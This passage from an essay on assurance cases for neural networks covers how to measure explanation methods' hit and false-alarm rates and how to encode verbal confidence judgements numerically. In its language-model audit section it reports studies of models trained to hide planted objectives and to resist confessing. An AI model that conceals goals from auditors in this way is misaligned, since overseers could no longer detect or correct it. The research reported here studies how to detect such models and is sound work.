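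TCAV produced fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, but it missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, as someone who hadn't thought of hospital tags would, TCAV did not distinguish flawed networks from clean ones.

The researchers also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Among people who had not been warned about spurious signals, no explanation method led them to clearly reject the flawed classifier. Among those who had been warned, only the TCAV group rejected it, with a median rating of 2. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts if testers compare explanations from flawed and clean networks more systematically. However, EDS measures what the explanations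 contain, and a person still has to notice it.

A method therefore has at least two hit rates, one for flaws that somebody suspects and another for flaws that nobody has thought of. The first applies if the engineer already worries about orange cones. She needs the second, which is likely to be much lower, to support the general claim that her network has no unintended properties.

### Audits of language models

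In a 2025 "auditing game", Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). That is a hit rate of 75%, with a 95% interval from roughly 30% to 95%. The interval understates the uncertainty for other models, because all the teams examined the same one. Teams could also use several techniques, so the result doesn't measure the success rate of any single method. The game can't produce a false-alarm rate either, because its only model was flawed.

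Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or loyalty to a country's interests, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which gave the model many varied fragments of text to complete, raised this to 58.0%.

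Tools that read the model's internals helped only on some targets. They raised the rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but lowered it by about four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. Some individual gains were larger than these averages. A sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into separate features, helped the investigator detect one model's opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without it.

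All 56 models were flawed, and the investigator had to submit ten guesses, any one of which could count as a hit. It would presumably submit ten guesses for a clean model too, so naming a behaviour has a likelihood ratio of 1. Measuring how often it names flattery for models that have other behaviours would be more useful. The 52 models without planted flattery could serve as controls, although some may flatter users anyway, because the researchers did not remove the original model's quirks.

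In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that used one to four of ten listed facts. The facts the rule didn't use are known negatives, so each model has built-in controls. An AI agent saw ten decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict the rest.

When the models had no training in explaining themselves, the agent was right 75.0% of the time without a tool and 79.7% with the best gradient-based method. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and other tools changed its accuracy by about one percentage point or less. The gradient methods also separated facts the rule used from facts it didn't, scoring above 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, while sparse autoencoders scored about 0.5. Most of the weaker tools seemed to show which fact was in the text,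 not whether it affected the decision.

### An audit with clean controls

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, also included models without planted flaws. They trained eight models to predict the outcome of a stroke and made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, such as a risk factor that worked in reverse. GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, audited each of the 32 models three times. It could request predictions but not see inside the models.

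The audit found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). It also listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean models (88%). If any listed problem counts as a flag, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1.

A stricter definition, under which a flag means that the first problem listed passes an automatic check against the model, recovers much of the value. In 68 of the 72 runs on flawed models, the planted flaw was listed first and passed the check. On clean models, the first problem passed in only 6 of 24 runs, so the ratio of the two flag rates is at least 3.8. The engineer has to fix this definition before she counts, and I expect the same is true for anyone testing a method that produces long lists.

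Here too, whether a model counts as "clean" depends on how large a flaw has to be before it matters for safety. Most of the reports that failed the check described steps that were in the models but were small, so whether those reports are false alarms depends on the same threshold.

### From two rates to a probability

Suppose the engineer tests her method on 20 flawed and 20 clean networks, and it flags 18 of the flawed ones and 4 of the clean ones. (These numbers are invented.) Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a flagged network is flawed:

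```
P(flaw | flag) = P(flag | flaw) · P(flaw) / P(flag)
```

The same formula holds for "no flaw". Dividing one by the other cancels P(flag) and leaves:

```
P(flaw | flag)        P(flag | flaw)        P(flaw)
-----------------  =  -----------------  ×  ----------
P(no flaw | flag)     P(flag | no flaw)     P(no flaw)

posterior odds     =  likelihood ratio   ×  prior odds
```

A flag has a likelihood ratio of (18/20)/(4/20), or 4.5. The absence of a flag has a ratio of (2/20)/(16/20), or 0.125. If she thinks beforehand that her own network has a 20% chance of the flaw, the prior odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A flag raises them to 1.125, or a probability of 53%. The absence of a flag lowers them to 0.031, or a probability of 3%.

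Among 1,000 networks like hers, 200 would have the flaw, and the method would flag 180 of them. It would also flag 160 of the 800 without it. So 180 of the 340 flagged networks, or 53%, would have the flaw, compared with 20 of the 660 unflagged networks, or 3%.

The prior has a large effect. If it were 2% instead of 20%, the same flag would raise the probability only to about 8%. The test on forty networks doesn't supply the prior, which has to come from experience with similar networks, if the company has any, or from somebody's judgement.

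### How much forty networks can show

With so few cases, both rates are uncertain. The usual approximation works with the logarithm of the ratio:

```
standard error = √(1/18 − 1/20 + 1/4 − 1/20) = 0.45
95% interval   = 4.5 · e^(±1.96 · 0.45) = about 1.9 to 10.9
```

The same calculation with 2 and 16 in place of 18 and 4 gives the interval for the absence of a flag. If we treat the 20% prior as exact, the results are:

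| Result | Likelihood ratio | 95% interval | Probability of flaw | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 4.5 | 1.9 to 10.9 | 53% | 32% to 73% |
| No flag | 0.125 | 0.03 to 0.47 | 3% | 1% to 11% |

So the rate estimated at 3% could actually be 11%, which may be too high for a safety claim. With ten times as many networks and the same rates, the interval after a flag would narrow to 46–60%.

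Small samples cause a worse problem when one of the counts is zero. If the method had flagged none of the 20 clean networks, the ratio would be infinite and a single flag would make the flaw certain, which 20 cases can't justify. Adding the imaginary success and failure from the opinion formulas to each group avoids this, giving a ratio of (19/22)/(1/22), or 19. With the original counts, the same addition gives (19/22)/(5/22), or 3.8, and a flag would raise the probability of the flaw from 20% to 49% instead of 53%.

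Repeating the method on the same network may add almost no evidence. In the stroke audit, the three runs on each model always agreed about the planted flaw, so Liu and Yang calculated their error margin as if they had 24 runs, not 72. An engineer who got three such flags and multiplied the odds by 4.5 each time would go from 20% to 96%, when the correct answer would still be 53%, the same as after one flag. The same caution applies to two heat-map methods that both rely on gradients.

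### Are planted flaws easier to find?

All of this assumes that the method finds natural flaws as often as planted ones, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Researchers usually plant a behaviour in a language model by briefly training it further on that behaviour alone, which can leave obvious traces.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes, in 61 models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. One of their detection tools, an activation oracle, is a language model that describes another model's internal activity in words. It identified the quirk 41.1% of the time. They then trained fresh models on the first models' answers, which passed on the quirk without the original training data. The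 oracle identified the quirk in these copies only 16.3% of the time, although it was about as strong as before.

Suppose the engineer's hit rate falls by the same factor, from 90% to 36%, while her false-alarm rate stays at 20%. The ratio for a flag drops from 4.5 to 1.8, so a flag now raises a 20% probability to 31%. The ratio for a clean result rises from 0.125 to 0.8, so a clean result now lowers a 20% probability only to 17%, instead of 3%. The clean result, which a safety argument would normally use, loses more of its value as evidence than the flag does.

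Zhong and colleagues reply that a tool which can't recover a simple planted rule is unlikely to solve the harder problem of auditing real models, so failure in an easy setting is still informative. This argument is sensible, but it applies only to methods that fail, and it assumes that the planted setting is easier.

*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) suggests that models with planted behaviours are not always a fair test of explanation methods. Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained 80 of the car-buying models from *Pando* with a gentler method, because the original training had damaged the models' general abilities. One internal tool, the logit lens, improved most on the models whose abilities recovered most, so its earlier failure may have been partly due to the damage. Among medical models with planted biases, those closest to the original model revealed less about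 a gender bias but more about a racial one. These are correlations, but they suggest that no fixed adjustment to the test results will correct for the effects of planting.

A better response is to plant the flaw in several ways and measure how much the hit rate varies, as Szablewski and colleagues recommend. If the method flags 90% of the networks built one way and 36% of those built another way, the argument should use 36% unless someone can explain why the real network resembles the first group.

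The engineer has an advantage over most auditors of language models because she can plant her flaw the way it would arise naturally, by training networks from scratch on photographs in which most construction signs stand next to cones. Adebayo and colleagues did much the same with hospital tags. She should also vary the strength of the shortcut, because a test set full of strong shortcuts would overstate her chance of finding a weak one. The stroke audit missed only one flaw, the smallest of the reversed risk factors.

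She could also add natural flaws to the test set, like the source tag in the horse pictures. But she can only add the ones people have already found, so a hit rate measured on them will probably also be too high.

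## How can a verbal judgement about an explanation be turned into a measure of uncertainty?

Testing a heat-map method on forty networks takes time, and many explanations come from methods that nobody has tested like this. An engineer who has studied the maps for her sign classifier can still state her conclusion in words: "It is very likely, with high confidence, that the model relies on the sign and not the background." Somebody has to turn that sentence into numbers before she can combine it with test results in a calculation.

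Someone who says with "high confidence" that a claim is "very likely" is judging both how probable the claim is and how well she thinks she knows that probability. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty with Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, 2016) illustrates the difference. We can be confident that the probability of a coin landing heads is one half. Somebody might also put the probability that Oswald killed Kennedy at one half, but with little confidence. The probability is the same in both cases, so it can't show this difference in confidence.

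Safety researchers have encoded verbal judgements about explanations as opinions in subjective logic, distributions over intervals, belief functions and fuzzy sets. The results differ a lot, even when these methods encode the same sentence.

### A grid from intelligence analysis

Pope and Jøsang (2005) wrote *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic* for intelligence analysts, who have to choose between rival explanations of incomplete reports. They built on Richard Heuer's method, in which the analyst draws a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. They wanted a calculation that could take both measured data and analysts' judgements, and used a grid to translate between words and subjective-logic opinions.

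The grid has nine levels of likelihood and five of confidence, so 45 cells. In Jøsang's later labels, likelihood runs from "absolutely not" through "chances about even" to "absolutely", and confidence runs from "no confidence" to "total confidence". The engineer's sentence belongs in the cell for "very likely" and "high confidence", one step below the top on both scales.

To find the opinion for a cell, we lay the grid over a triangle that contains every possible opinion. Its corners represent complete belief, complete disbelief and complete uncertainty. A confidence level covers a range of uncertainty u, so it forms a horizontal band across the triangle. A likelihood level covers a range of the expected probability E, which is the belief b plus a share of the uncertainty that depends on the base rate a:

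```
E = b + a·u

which gives   b = E − a·u
              d = 1 − E − (1 − a)·u
```

The cell is the area where the band and the range of E overlap, and Pope and Jøsang use the centre of the part that lies inside the triangle. Their grid is an example, and they expect each application to choose its own levels and limits, perhaps from the verbal scales that intelligence services already use or from psychological experiments.

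Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A Deductive Approach to Safety Assurance*, used the grid in a safety argument for a traffic-sign classifier. Their argument assumed that the camera was working correctly, within its operating range and in the specified weather. They supposed that no measurements of this were available, judged the assumption "very likely true with high confidence", and obtained the opinion (0.874, 0.051, 0.075). At a base rate of 0.5, the expected probability is 0.874 + 0.5 × 0.075, or 0.91. The 95% interval starts at 0.78.

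That judgement was about a camera, but the grid is not specific to cameras, so the engineer could assign the same opinion to her claim about the network. She would have trouble defending the opinion's three decimal places, though, because Herd and colleagues do not say which cell boundaries produced them.

### The base rate decides which judgements are possible

Some cells lie outside the triangle because disbelief can't be negative, which limits E to at most 1 − (1 − a)·u. So somebody with little evidence has to stay fairly close to the base rate. Jøsang gives the example of tuberculosis, which is rare. A doctor who knows almost nothing about a patient can say that the patient is probably not infected, but would be wrong to say "likely infected, with high uncertainty", because only evidence could raise the probability that far above the base rate.

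If the engineer wants an expected probability of 0.91, her uncertainty can be at most 0.09/(1 − a), where a is the base rate. At a base rate of 0.5, that limit is 0.18. At 0.2 it is only 0.11, so she couldn't call the claim very likely while expressing much doubt about her evidence. At 0.8 her uncertainty could be as high as 0.45, but then 0.36 of the 0.91 would come from the base rate.

If the company has records of similar networks, it can use the share that relied on the sign as the base rate. For a hypothesis about a one-off event, Pope and Jøsang recommend dividing the probability equally among the possibilities, and strongly discourage anything else. They worry that an analyst who adjusts the base rate for a piece of evidence will later count that evidence again.

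A problem with equal division is that the answer depends on how we list the possibilities. If the engineer lists "sign" and "background", her claim has a base rate of 1/2. If she splits the background into "orange cones" and "everything else", the base rate falls to 1/3, even though she has learned nothing new about the network. The highest uncertainty she can combine with a probability of 0.91 then falls from 0.18 to 0.135.

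### Twenty-five trials that nobody ran

The formulas that turn an opinion back into counts show how much evidence the sentence is worth in a calculation. With the usual prior weight W of 2:

```
successes   r = W·b/u = 2 × 0.874 / 0.075 = 23.3
failures    s = W·d/u = 2 × 0.051 / 0.075 =  1.4
total   r + s = W·(1 − u)/u              = 24.7
```

These successes and failures are imaginary. Their total depends only on u, so the words "high confidence" determine the number of trials, while "very likely", together with the base rate, determines how many of them are successes.

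The engineer looked at twenty heat maps, so the opinion represents more evidence than she had, even if we treat every map as a faithful and independent observation of what the network relies on. Herd and colleagues base their opinion about missed signs on 510 test images, so the sentence about the camera counts for about a twentieth as much as the test. That proportion follows from the position of a cell in a triangle and nobody chose it, though it may seem suitably modest.

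Small changes in u have large effects on the total:

| Uncertainty | Imaginary trials |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 38 |
| 0.075 | 24.7 |
| 0.125 | 14 |
| 0.2 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 2 |

Suppose a team decides that "high confidence" covers uncertainties from 0.05 to 0.2 (invented limits). The midpoint is an uncertainty of 0.125, which corresponds to 14 trials. But the limits themselves correspond to 38 and 8 trials, and the midpoint of those is 23. Choosing the middle of the range is therefore not neutral, because the result depends on whether we measure the range in uncertainty or in trials.

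The most direct justification for a figure of about 25 would be a record of the engineer's earlier judgements. If she had used the same words about 25 other networks, and later investigation had proved her right about 23 or 24 of them, the counts would come from actual cases. Few engineers are likely to have such a record, and the accuracy of experts without one is a separate problem.

The opinion can also come from the method's track record. In the invented test on forty networks, the method left 18 unflagged, of which 16 had no flaw. Entering r = 16 and s = 2 gives the opinion (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). This is weaker than the opinion from the grid, but it is based on 18 observed cases. It applies to a network that had an even chance of the flaw before the method was applied, because half of the test networks were flawed.

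Another option is to count the doubts, or defeaters, that a team has ruled out. fortiss' *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases* describes a software tool that calculates belief, disbelief and uncertainty from this count. The tool follows an approach that Duan and colleagues proposed in *Representation of Confidence in Assurance Cases Using the Beta Distribution* (2016), which expresses confidence in an argument as a Beta distribution. In the tool's example, the team has ruled out 15 of 29 doubts about the top claim. Counting the 14 open doubts as failures gives a belief of 0.48, a disbelief of 0.45 and an uncertainty of 0.06, and leaving them out gives 0.88, 0 and 0.12. A reviewer can at least check the list of doubts, but the result has the same weaknesses as the defeater score.

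The engineer can also ask herself whether the number describes how she would react to bad news. Imagine that she replaces the background in five photographs, leaving the sign untouched, and the network changes its answer every time. Adding five failures to her imaginary trials gives:

```
E = (23.3 + 1) / (23.3 + 6.4 + 2) = 0.77
```

She would still be 77% sure that the network relies on the sign and not the background, although most engineers would probably drop the claim. One bad result in a long series changes a success rate only slightly, but one well-designed experiment can refute a claim about a single network.

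### A better question to ask the engineer

Pope and Jøsang also give a reason to doubt the wording of the judgement. They distinguish evidence that helps cause an event from evidence that merely tends to accompany it. A low-pressure system causes rain, whereas a soggy lawn accompanies rain but could also be caused by a sprinkler. For the second kind, they recommend asking how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and how likely if it were false.

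Their example comes from Stech and Elässer, who studied how analysts fall for deception. Suppose sensors detect krypton gas in an oil-producing country. An analyst who asks "Given the krypton, how likely is a nuclear enrichment programme?" may well answer "very likely", because enrichment releases the gas. An analyst who asks "How likely is krypton without an enrichment programme?" is more likely to remember that engineers also use krypton to find leaks in pipelines.

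Like the soggy lawn, a heat map is an effect, and its cause is what the network relies on. The engineer should therefore judge how likely these maps would be if the network relied on the sign, and how likely if it relied on the background. Suppose she answers "very likely" (0.91) to the first and "likely" (0.75) to the second. Starting from even odds, the probability that her network relies on the sign is 0.91/(0.91 + 0.75), or 55%.

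Her original sentence, which gave 91%, was honest, but she could write it without answering the second question. These two verbal judgements correspond to the two rates she would get by testing the method on networks with and without the flaw.

### Five intervals in a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables, each with a table or formula for its probability given the variables that influence it. In *Towards Measurement of Confidence in Safety Cases*, Denney, Pai and Habli used one to assess the claim that an unmanned aircraft's autopilot correctly calculates the angle at which air meets the wing. Their evidence included wind-tunnel data, an expert review and a computer-generated proof that the software matched its specification.

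Every variable in their network is a level of confidence with five possible states, which divide the range from 0 to 1 equally. "Very low" runs from 0 to 0.2, "low" from 0.2 to 0.4, "medium" from 0.4 to 0.6, "high" from 0.6 to 0.8 and "very high" from 0.8 to 1. To enter a judgement, the assessor draws a normal curve over this range and cuts it off at both ends:

```
density of x  ∝  exp( −(x − μ)² / (2σ²) )     for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1
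```

The centre μ is the judged level of confidence, and the variance σ² measures how unsure the assessor is about that level. The area under the curve over each interval is the probability of the corresponding state.

Denney and colleagues set μ to 0.9 and σ² to 0.05 for the wind-tunnel calibration, where the 0.9 comes from the experiment's 90% confidence level. They use the same values for the proof, where the 0.9 represents somebody's "very high" confidence, so the values in the network don't show which 0.9 came from data.

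If we translate "very likely" as 0.9 and borrow the variance of 0.05, the engineer's sentence becomes a 51% probability of "very high", 35% of "high", 11% of "medium" and about 2% of anything lower. The average drops from 0.9 to 0.78, which moves it from the "very high" interval to "high", because the curve is so wide that about a third of it lies above 1 and is cut off. With a variance of 0.0025, 98% of the probability would be in "very high" and the average would stay at 0.9, but there is no rule for choosing which variance represents "high confidence".

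The right centre may not be 0.9 either. All the states in this network are levels of confidence, so another assessor might match the words "high confidence" to the "high" state and centre the curve on 0.7.

Some Bayesian networks cannot record the second judgement. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) describes a method by Hobbs and Lloyd in which the user gives each piece of evidence a single probability. The engineer would enter 0.91, and so would a colleague who had formed the same impression after glancing at one heat map.

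### Belief functions

Dempster-Shafer theory, which is older than subjective logic, divides a total "mass" of 1 among sets of possibilities. A claim that is either true or false has three such sets:

```
m(true) + m(false) + m(true or false) = 1

belief       = m(true)
plausibility = m(true) + m(true or false) = 1 − m(false)
```

Mass on "true or false" represents a lack of evidence either way. The three masses correspond to belief, disbelief and uncertainty in an opinion, which also has a base rate. *Support for argument structures review and assessment* uses this correspondence to place verbal scales on the same triangle as the grid, where reviewers can also mark their assessments by eye. It then stores the results as belief functions.

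Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet (2024), in *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure*, collect expert judgements and convert them into numbers for a calculation with belief functions. As Diemert and Weber describe the method, the expert gives a "decision" on each piece of evidence, on a five-level scale from fully rejectable to fully acceptable, and rates their confidence in that decision, also on five levels.

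Some pairs are not allowed. Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, gives the example of a claim that is fully acceptable with no confidence. The restriction has the same origin as the missing cells in the grid, since an extreme decision needs evidence behind it. A simple conversion that produces such a restriction treats the decision D as an expected probability at a base rate of 0.5, and the confidence C as the share of mass that is not uncertain:

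```
m(true)          = D − (1 − C)/2
m(false)         = 1 − D − (1 − C)/2
m(true or false) = 1 − C
```

If we assume the five levels on each scale are evenly spaced, they stand for 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the engineer chooses the second-highest level on both scales, belief is 0.625, disbelief is 0.125 and the uncertain mass is 0.25. Read as an opinion with W = 2, these values are equivalent to five successes and one failure, compared with 23.3 successes and 1.4 failures from the grid.

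She might feel that "very likely" deserves the highest decision, D = 1. But with a confidence of C = 0.75, the mass on "false" would be −0.125, which is impossible. The five-level scale is too coarse to express her judgement, so she has to lower the decision to 0.75 or raise her confidence to 1, which would leave no uncertainty.

A different formula would avoid this. If D meant the share of the committed mass that favours the claim, then m(true) would be D × C, and the same two answers would give a belief of 0.75, no disbelief and an uncertain mass of 0.25, equivalent to six successes and no failures. However, "fully acceptable with no confidence" would also be a valid answer under this formula, and would give complete uncertainty.

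The even spacing is doubtful too. Diemert reports a survey by Cyra and Górski in which people assessed several argument steps on two such scales. Their answers suggested that the distance from "high" to "very high" confidence differed from the distance from "very high" to "for sure". Later work has continued to adjust the conversion. *Confidence Assessment Framework for Safety Arguments* tried its version in a survey of safety experts, and *Quantifying confidence of safety cases with belief functions* offers an improved way to elicit opinions. Idmessaoud and colleagues present a purely qualitative version alongside their numerical one.

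### Nine fuzzy levels in Certus

Certus is a small computer language that Diemert designed for writing beliefs into an assurance argument. The user labels each piece of evidence with one of nine levels: reject, very opposed, opposed, skeptical, uncertain, low, high, very high or certain. Each level is a fuzzy set on a scale from −1, where the claim is surely false, to +1, where it is surely true.

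An ordinary set either contains a number or doesn't. A fuzzy set contains it to a degree μ between 0 and 1. The two levels closest to the engineer's sentence are:

```
very high:  μ = 0 up to 0.7, rises to 1 at 0.8, stays at 1 up to +1
high:       μ = 0 up to 0.4, rises to 1 at 0.5, stays at 1 up to 0.8,
            falls to 0 at 0.9
```

A belief of 0.85 therefore has full membership in "very high" and half membership in "high". The overlap fits the way people use such words, because they don't usually draw a sharp border between them.

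The numbers on the scale are not probabilities. They come from possibility theory, which uses two measures. The possibility of a claim is how far the evidence leaves it open, and its necessity is how far the evidence requires it to be true:

```
belief x from −1 to 0:   possibility = 1 + x    necessity = 0
belief x from 0 to +1:   possibility = 1        necessity = x
```

Diemert prints −x as the possibility for negative beliefs, but 1 + x fits the end points and the plotted levels. The necessity of a claim is 1 minus the possibility of its opposite. At a belief of 0.85, the possibility that the network does not rely on the sign is 0.15. This isn't a 15% chance, because the possibilities of a claim and its opposite don't have to add up to 1; for example, both are 1 when we know nothing.

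The engineer would presumably choose "very high", which keeps the first half of her sentence but loses her confidence, because the levels have no separate place for it. Certus lets users draw their own sets, so she could express weaker confidence with a wider set, but she would have to decide how wide the set for "high confidence" should be. Jøsang's coin and murder examples would both get the label "uncertain", which covers claims that could go either way for any reason.

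Diemert makes a reasonable case for using words instead of numbers. Two experts who disagree over 0.62 and 0.71 might both accept "moderate". If a company says it is 88% confident that its system will not harm anyone, people may take this to mean that it will cause harm 12 times in 100, whereas a Certus label does not imply any number of trials. But the levels are still defined by numbers. Someone chose 0.7 as the point where "very high" starts to apply and 0.8 as the point where it applies fully, and an engineer who picks that label accepts those numbers, whether or not she has seen them.

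### Is the belief vague, or the claim?

Jøsang's distinction between fuzzy sets and opinions exposes another problem with the sentence. Fuzzy sets suit a vague category such as "tall", even when we can measure a person's height exactly. Opinions are for cases where the category is definite but we may be unsure whether something belongs to it, such as whether the aircraft on the screen is an enemy aircraft.

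Relying on the sign and not the background is a matter of degree, like being tall. A network could use the sign for most of its answer and the background for the rest, and it might do so on only some images. When the engineer says "very likely", she may mean that the claim is probably true or that the network relies mostly on the sign. An opinion of (0.874, 0.051, 0.075) would be wrong for the second meaning, because she might be certain that the network relies on the sign to a degree of 90%.

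Certus does not solve this problem, because its fuzzy sets describe the belief and not the claim. The best remedy is to make the claim definite before asking anyone to judge it. For example, an engineer could write that replacing the background changes the network's prediction on at most 1% of construction signs (an illustrative threshold). Two engineers would then be judging the same claim, and a test could prove them wrong.

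### One sentence in five encodings

| Encoding | Result | What happens to "high confidence" |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion from the grid | Belief 0.874, disbelief 0.051, uncertainty 0.075 | Sets the number of imaginary trials at 24.7 |
| Bayesian network with five intervals | 51% very high, 35% high, 13% lower | Becomes a variance that the assessor chooses |
| Bayesian network with one probability | 0.91 | Disappears |
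| Belief function with five even levels | Belief 0.625, disbelief 0.125, uncertain mass 0.25 | Sets the uncertain mass, equivalent to 6 trials |
| Certus | "Very high" | Disappears unless the user draws a new set |

None of these encodings records why the engineer reached her conclusion. If a colleague studies the same twenty maps and reports the same opinion, the numbers will look like a second piece of evidence. Her "high confidence" may also already allow for the chance that the maps are unfaithful. If somebody later weakens the opinion for that reason, they count the same doubt twice. The written reasons need to be kept with the number, because the person who combines the results can't avoid these mistakes without them.

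### How the ranking of evidence can change

The ranking of the numbers, like their exact values, can depend on the scheme. This matters even to a team that distrusts the exact values and uses only the ranking, for instance to decide which part of an argument needs more work.

Suppose the engineer also looks at concept scores and finds them slightly more favourable than the heat maps, but is less confident in them. Her opinion is (0.874, 0.051, 0.075) from the heat maps and (0.86, 0, 0.14) from the concept scores, where the second set of values is invented. Both opinions have a base rate of 0.5.

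| Measure | Heat maps | Concept scores | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected probability | 0.91 | 0.93 | Concept scores |
| Lower end of 95% interval | 0.78 | 0.76 | Heat maps |
| Belief | 0.874 | 0.86 | Heat maps |
| Plausibility | 0.949 | 1 | Concept scores |
| Interval containing the expected probability | Very high | Very high | Tie |

Pope and Jøsang rank opinions by expected probability and use uncertainty only to break ties, so they would put the concept scores first. Herd and colleagues report the lower bound of the interval to show how much uncertainty remains, and ranking by that bound would put the heat maps first. Both papers use subjective logic, and neither ranking is wrong. The opinions differ in both likelihood and confidence, and a single ranking has to trade one against the other. A safety engineer would usually have good reason to prefer the lower bound because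 it penalises thin evidence, but that choice depends on how cautious the engineer wants to be and can't be derived from the opinions themselves.

Reusing a label on a different scale can also reverse its meaning. In Certus, "low" means a weak belief that the claim is true, so it ranks above "uncertain". On the five-interval scale of Denney and colleagues, "low" ranks below "medium", the interval that includes 0.5. A company that moved its assessments from Certus to this scale and kept the labels would turn weak support for a claim into a rating worse than no information.

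### What is convention and what could be measured

Some parts of these schemes, such as the missing cells in the grid, follow from the mathematics, but others are choices made for convenience: the number of levels, the boundaries between them, the use of a cell's centre, the equal intervals, the variance of the normal curve and the points where a fuzzy level begins.

The prior weight, W, is partly a choice. Jøsang defends W = 2 because it makes all success rates equally plausible before any evidence, and because a larger value would make the distribution respond too slowly to new observations. When words are converted into imaginary evidence, W directly affects the amount of that evidence. If a team used W = 4 and kept the opinion from the grid, the sentence would count as 49 trials instead of 25.

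Experiments could replace some of these choices with data. Researchers can ask engineers what range of probabilities they mean by "very likely", and a company can check how often its "very likely" claims turn out to be true. Confidence levels are harder to set this way, because asking people what they mean by "high confidence" doesn't establish how many test results their judgement should outweigh.

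Until somebody has such data, a team can at least settle its conversion table before anyone looks at the explanations, so that nobody can choose the boundaries to suit the result. It can then repeat the calculation with the least and most generous readings of the words. With the invented limits for "high confidence" and an expected probability of 0.9, the engineer's sentence counts as 8 successes and no failures on the least generous reading, which puts the lower end of the 95% interval at 0.66. On the most generous reading, it counts as 35 successes and 3 failures, and the lower end is 0.79. If the argument needs a lower bound of 0.75, its success depends on where the team set the cell's boundaries.

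## How far can the experts who supply these judgements be relied on?

A conversion table can make sure that every engineer's "very likely" becomes the same opinion, but not that every engineer means the same thing by it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public sentences from US intelligence reports that contained terms such as "likely" and "very unlikely". For each sentence, people gave the lowest, best and highest probability that they thought the authors had in mind. The intelligence agencies have an official range for each term, so the researchers could measure how well the two ranges matched:

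```
overlap = width that both ranges share / width from the lowest end to the highest
```

The official range for "very unlikely" is 5–20%. If someone answers 1–15%, the two ranges share 10 percentage points (5 to 15) out of the 19 they cover together (1 to 20), so the overlap is 53%.

People who saw only the words had an average overlap of 32%. A link to the official table raised the average to just 39%, partly because fewer than half clicked on it. Printing the range in brackets after the word raised the average to 66%.

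Professionals also disagree about what "likely" means. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took it to mean a probability of 50% or less, and one took it to mean 8%. Official scales define the word differently too. A probability of 85% counts as "likely" on the European Food Safety Authority's scale, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, but is above the US intelligence range for "likely", which stops at 80%.

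These differences are large enough to change whether an argument succeeds. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 24 studies, found that people put "very likely" at 84% on average. The grid gave the engineer's sentence an expected probability of 0.91. If she meant 0.84, with the same uncertainty of 0.075, the lower end of her 95% interval falls from 0.78 to about 0.68, and an argument that needs a lower bound of 0.75 fails.

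*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that, according to several reviews, individuals use probability words fairly consistently and most of the variation is between people. But it also cites studies in which the same person's reading of a word changed with the context. So rather than ask each engineer once what she means by each word, it is safer for a company to ask for a number every time and keep the words as an explanation. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that did this for eight years. Its analysts resisted at first because numbers seemed to imply a scientific measurement, but they got used to them.

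### Estimates in rounds

Asking for numbers removes the ambiguity, but the numbers may still be wrong. Structured elicitation tries to improve them by controlling how a group of experts forms its judgement. The oldest well-known procedure is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer separately in writing, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of their answers and reasons, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds. According to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), a three-round study usually takes three to four months.

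The IDEA protocol is a more recent variant. Suppose a company wants to know on what share of construction signs the network would change its answer if someone replaced the background. The protocol has four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the same material alone and gives four numbers: the lowest plausible share, the highest plausible share, a best guess, and how sure they are that the true share lies between the first two.
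2. **Discuss.** The group compares its answers and reasons with the help of a facilitator. The aim is to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, not to reach agreement.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second set of numbers.
4. **Aggregate.** The facilitator combines the second answers mathematically, for instance by averaging them.

The fourth number is meant to reduce overconfidence. People asked for a 90% range tend to make it too narrow, so the protocol lets them choose a range first and then judge how much they trust it.

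The second round usually brings experts closer together. *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates* used the protocol to estimate how African wildlife copes with different land uses, and the spread among experts fell for 85% of the animal scores and 88% of the plant scores. But experts can converge on a wrong answer, so better evidence comes from checking their judgements against answers that are established later. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* cites work in which groups using the protocol accurately predicted which published research findings would replicate. This is encouraging, but experts predicting replication can learn from a long record of successes and failures, and there is no such record for the inner workings of a sign classifier.

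### Two groups with the same evidence

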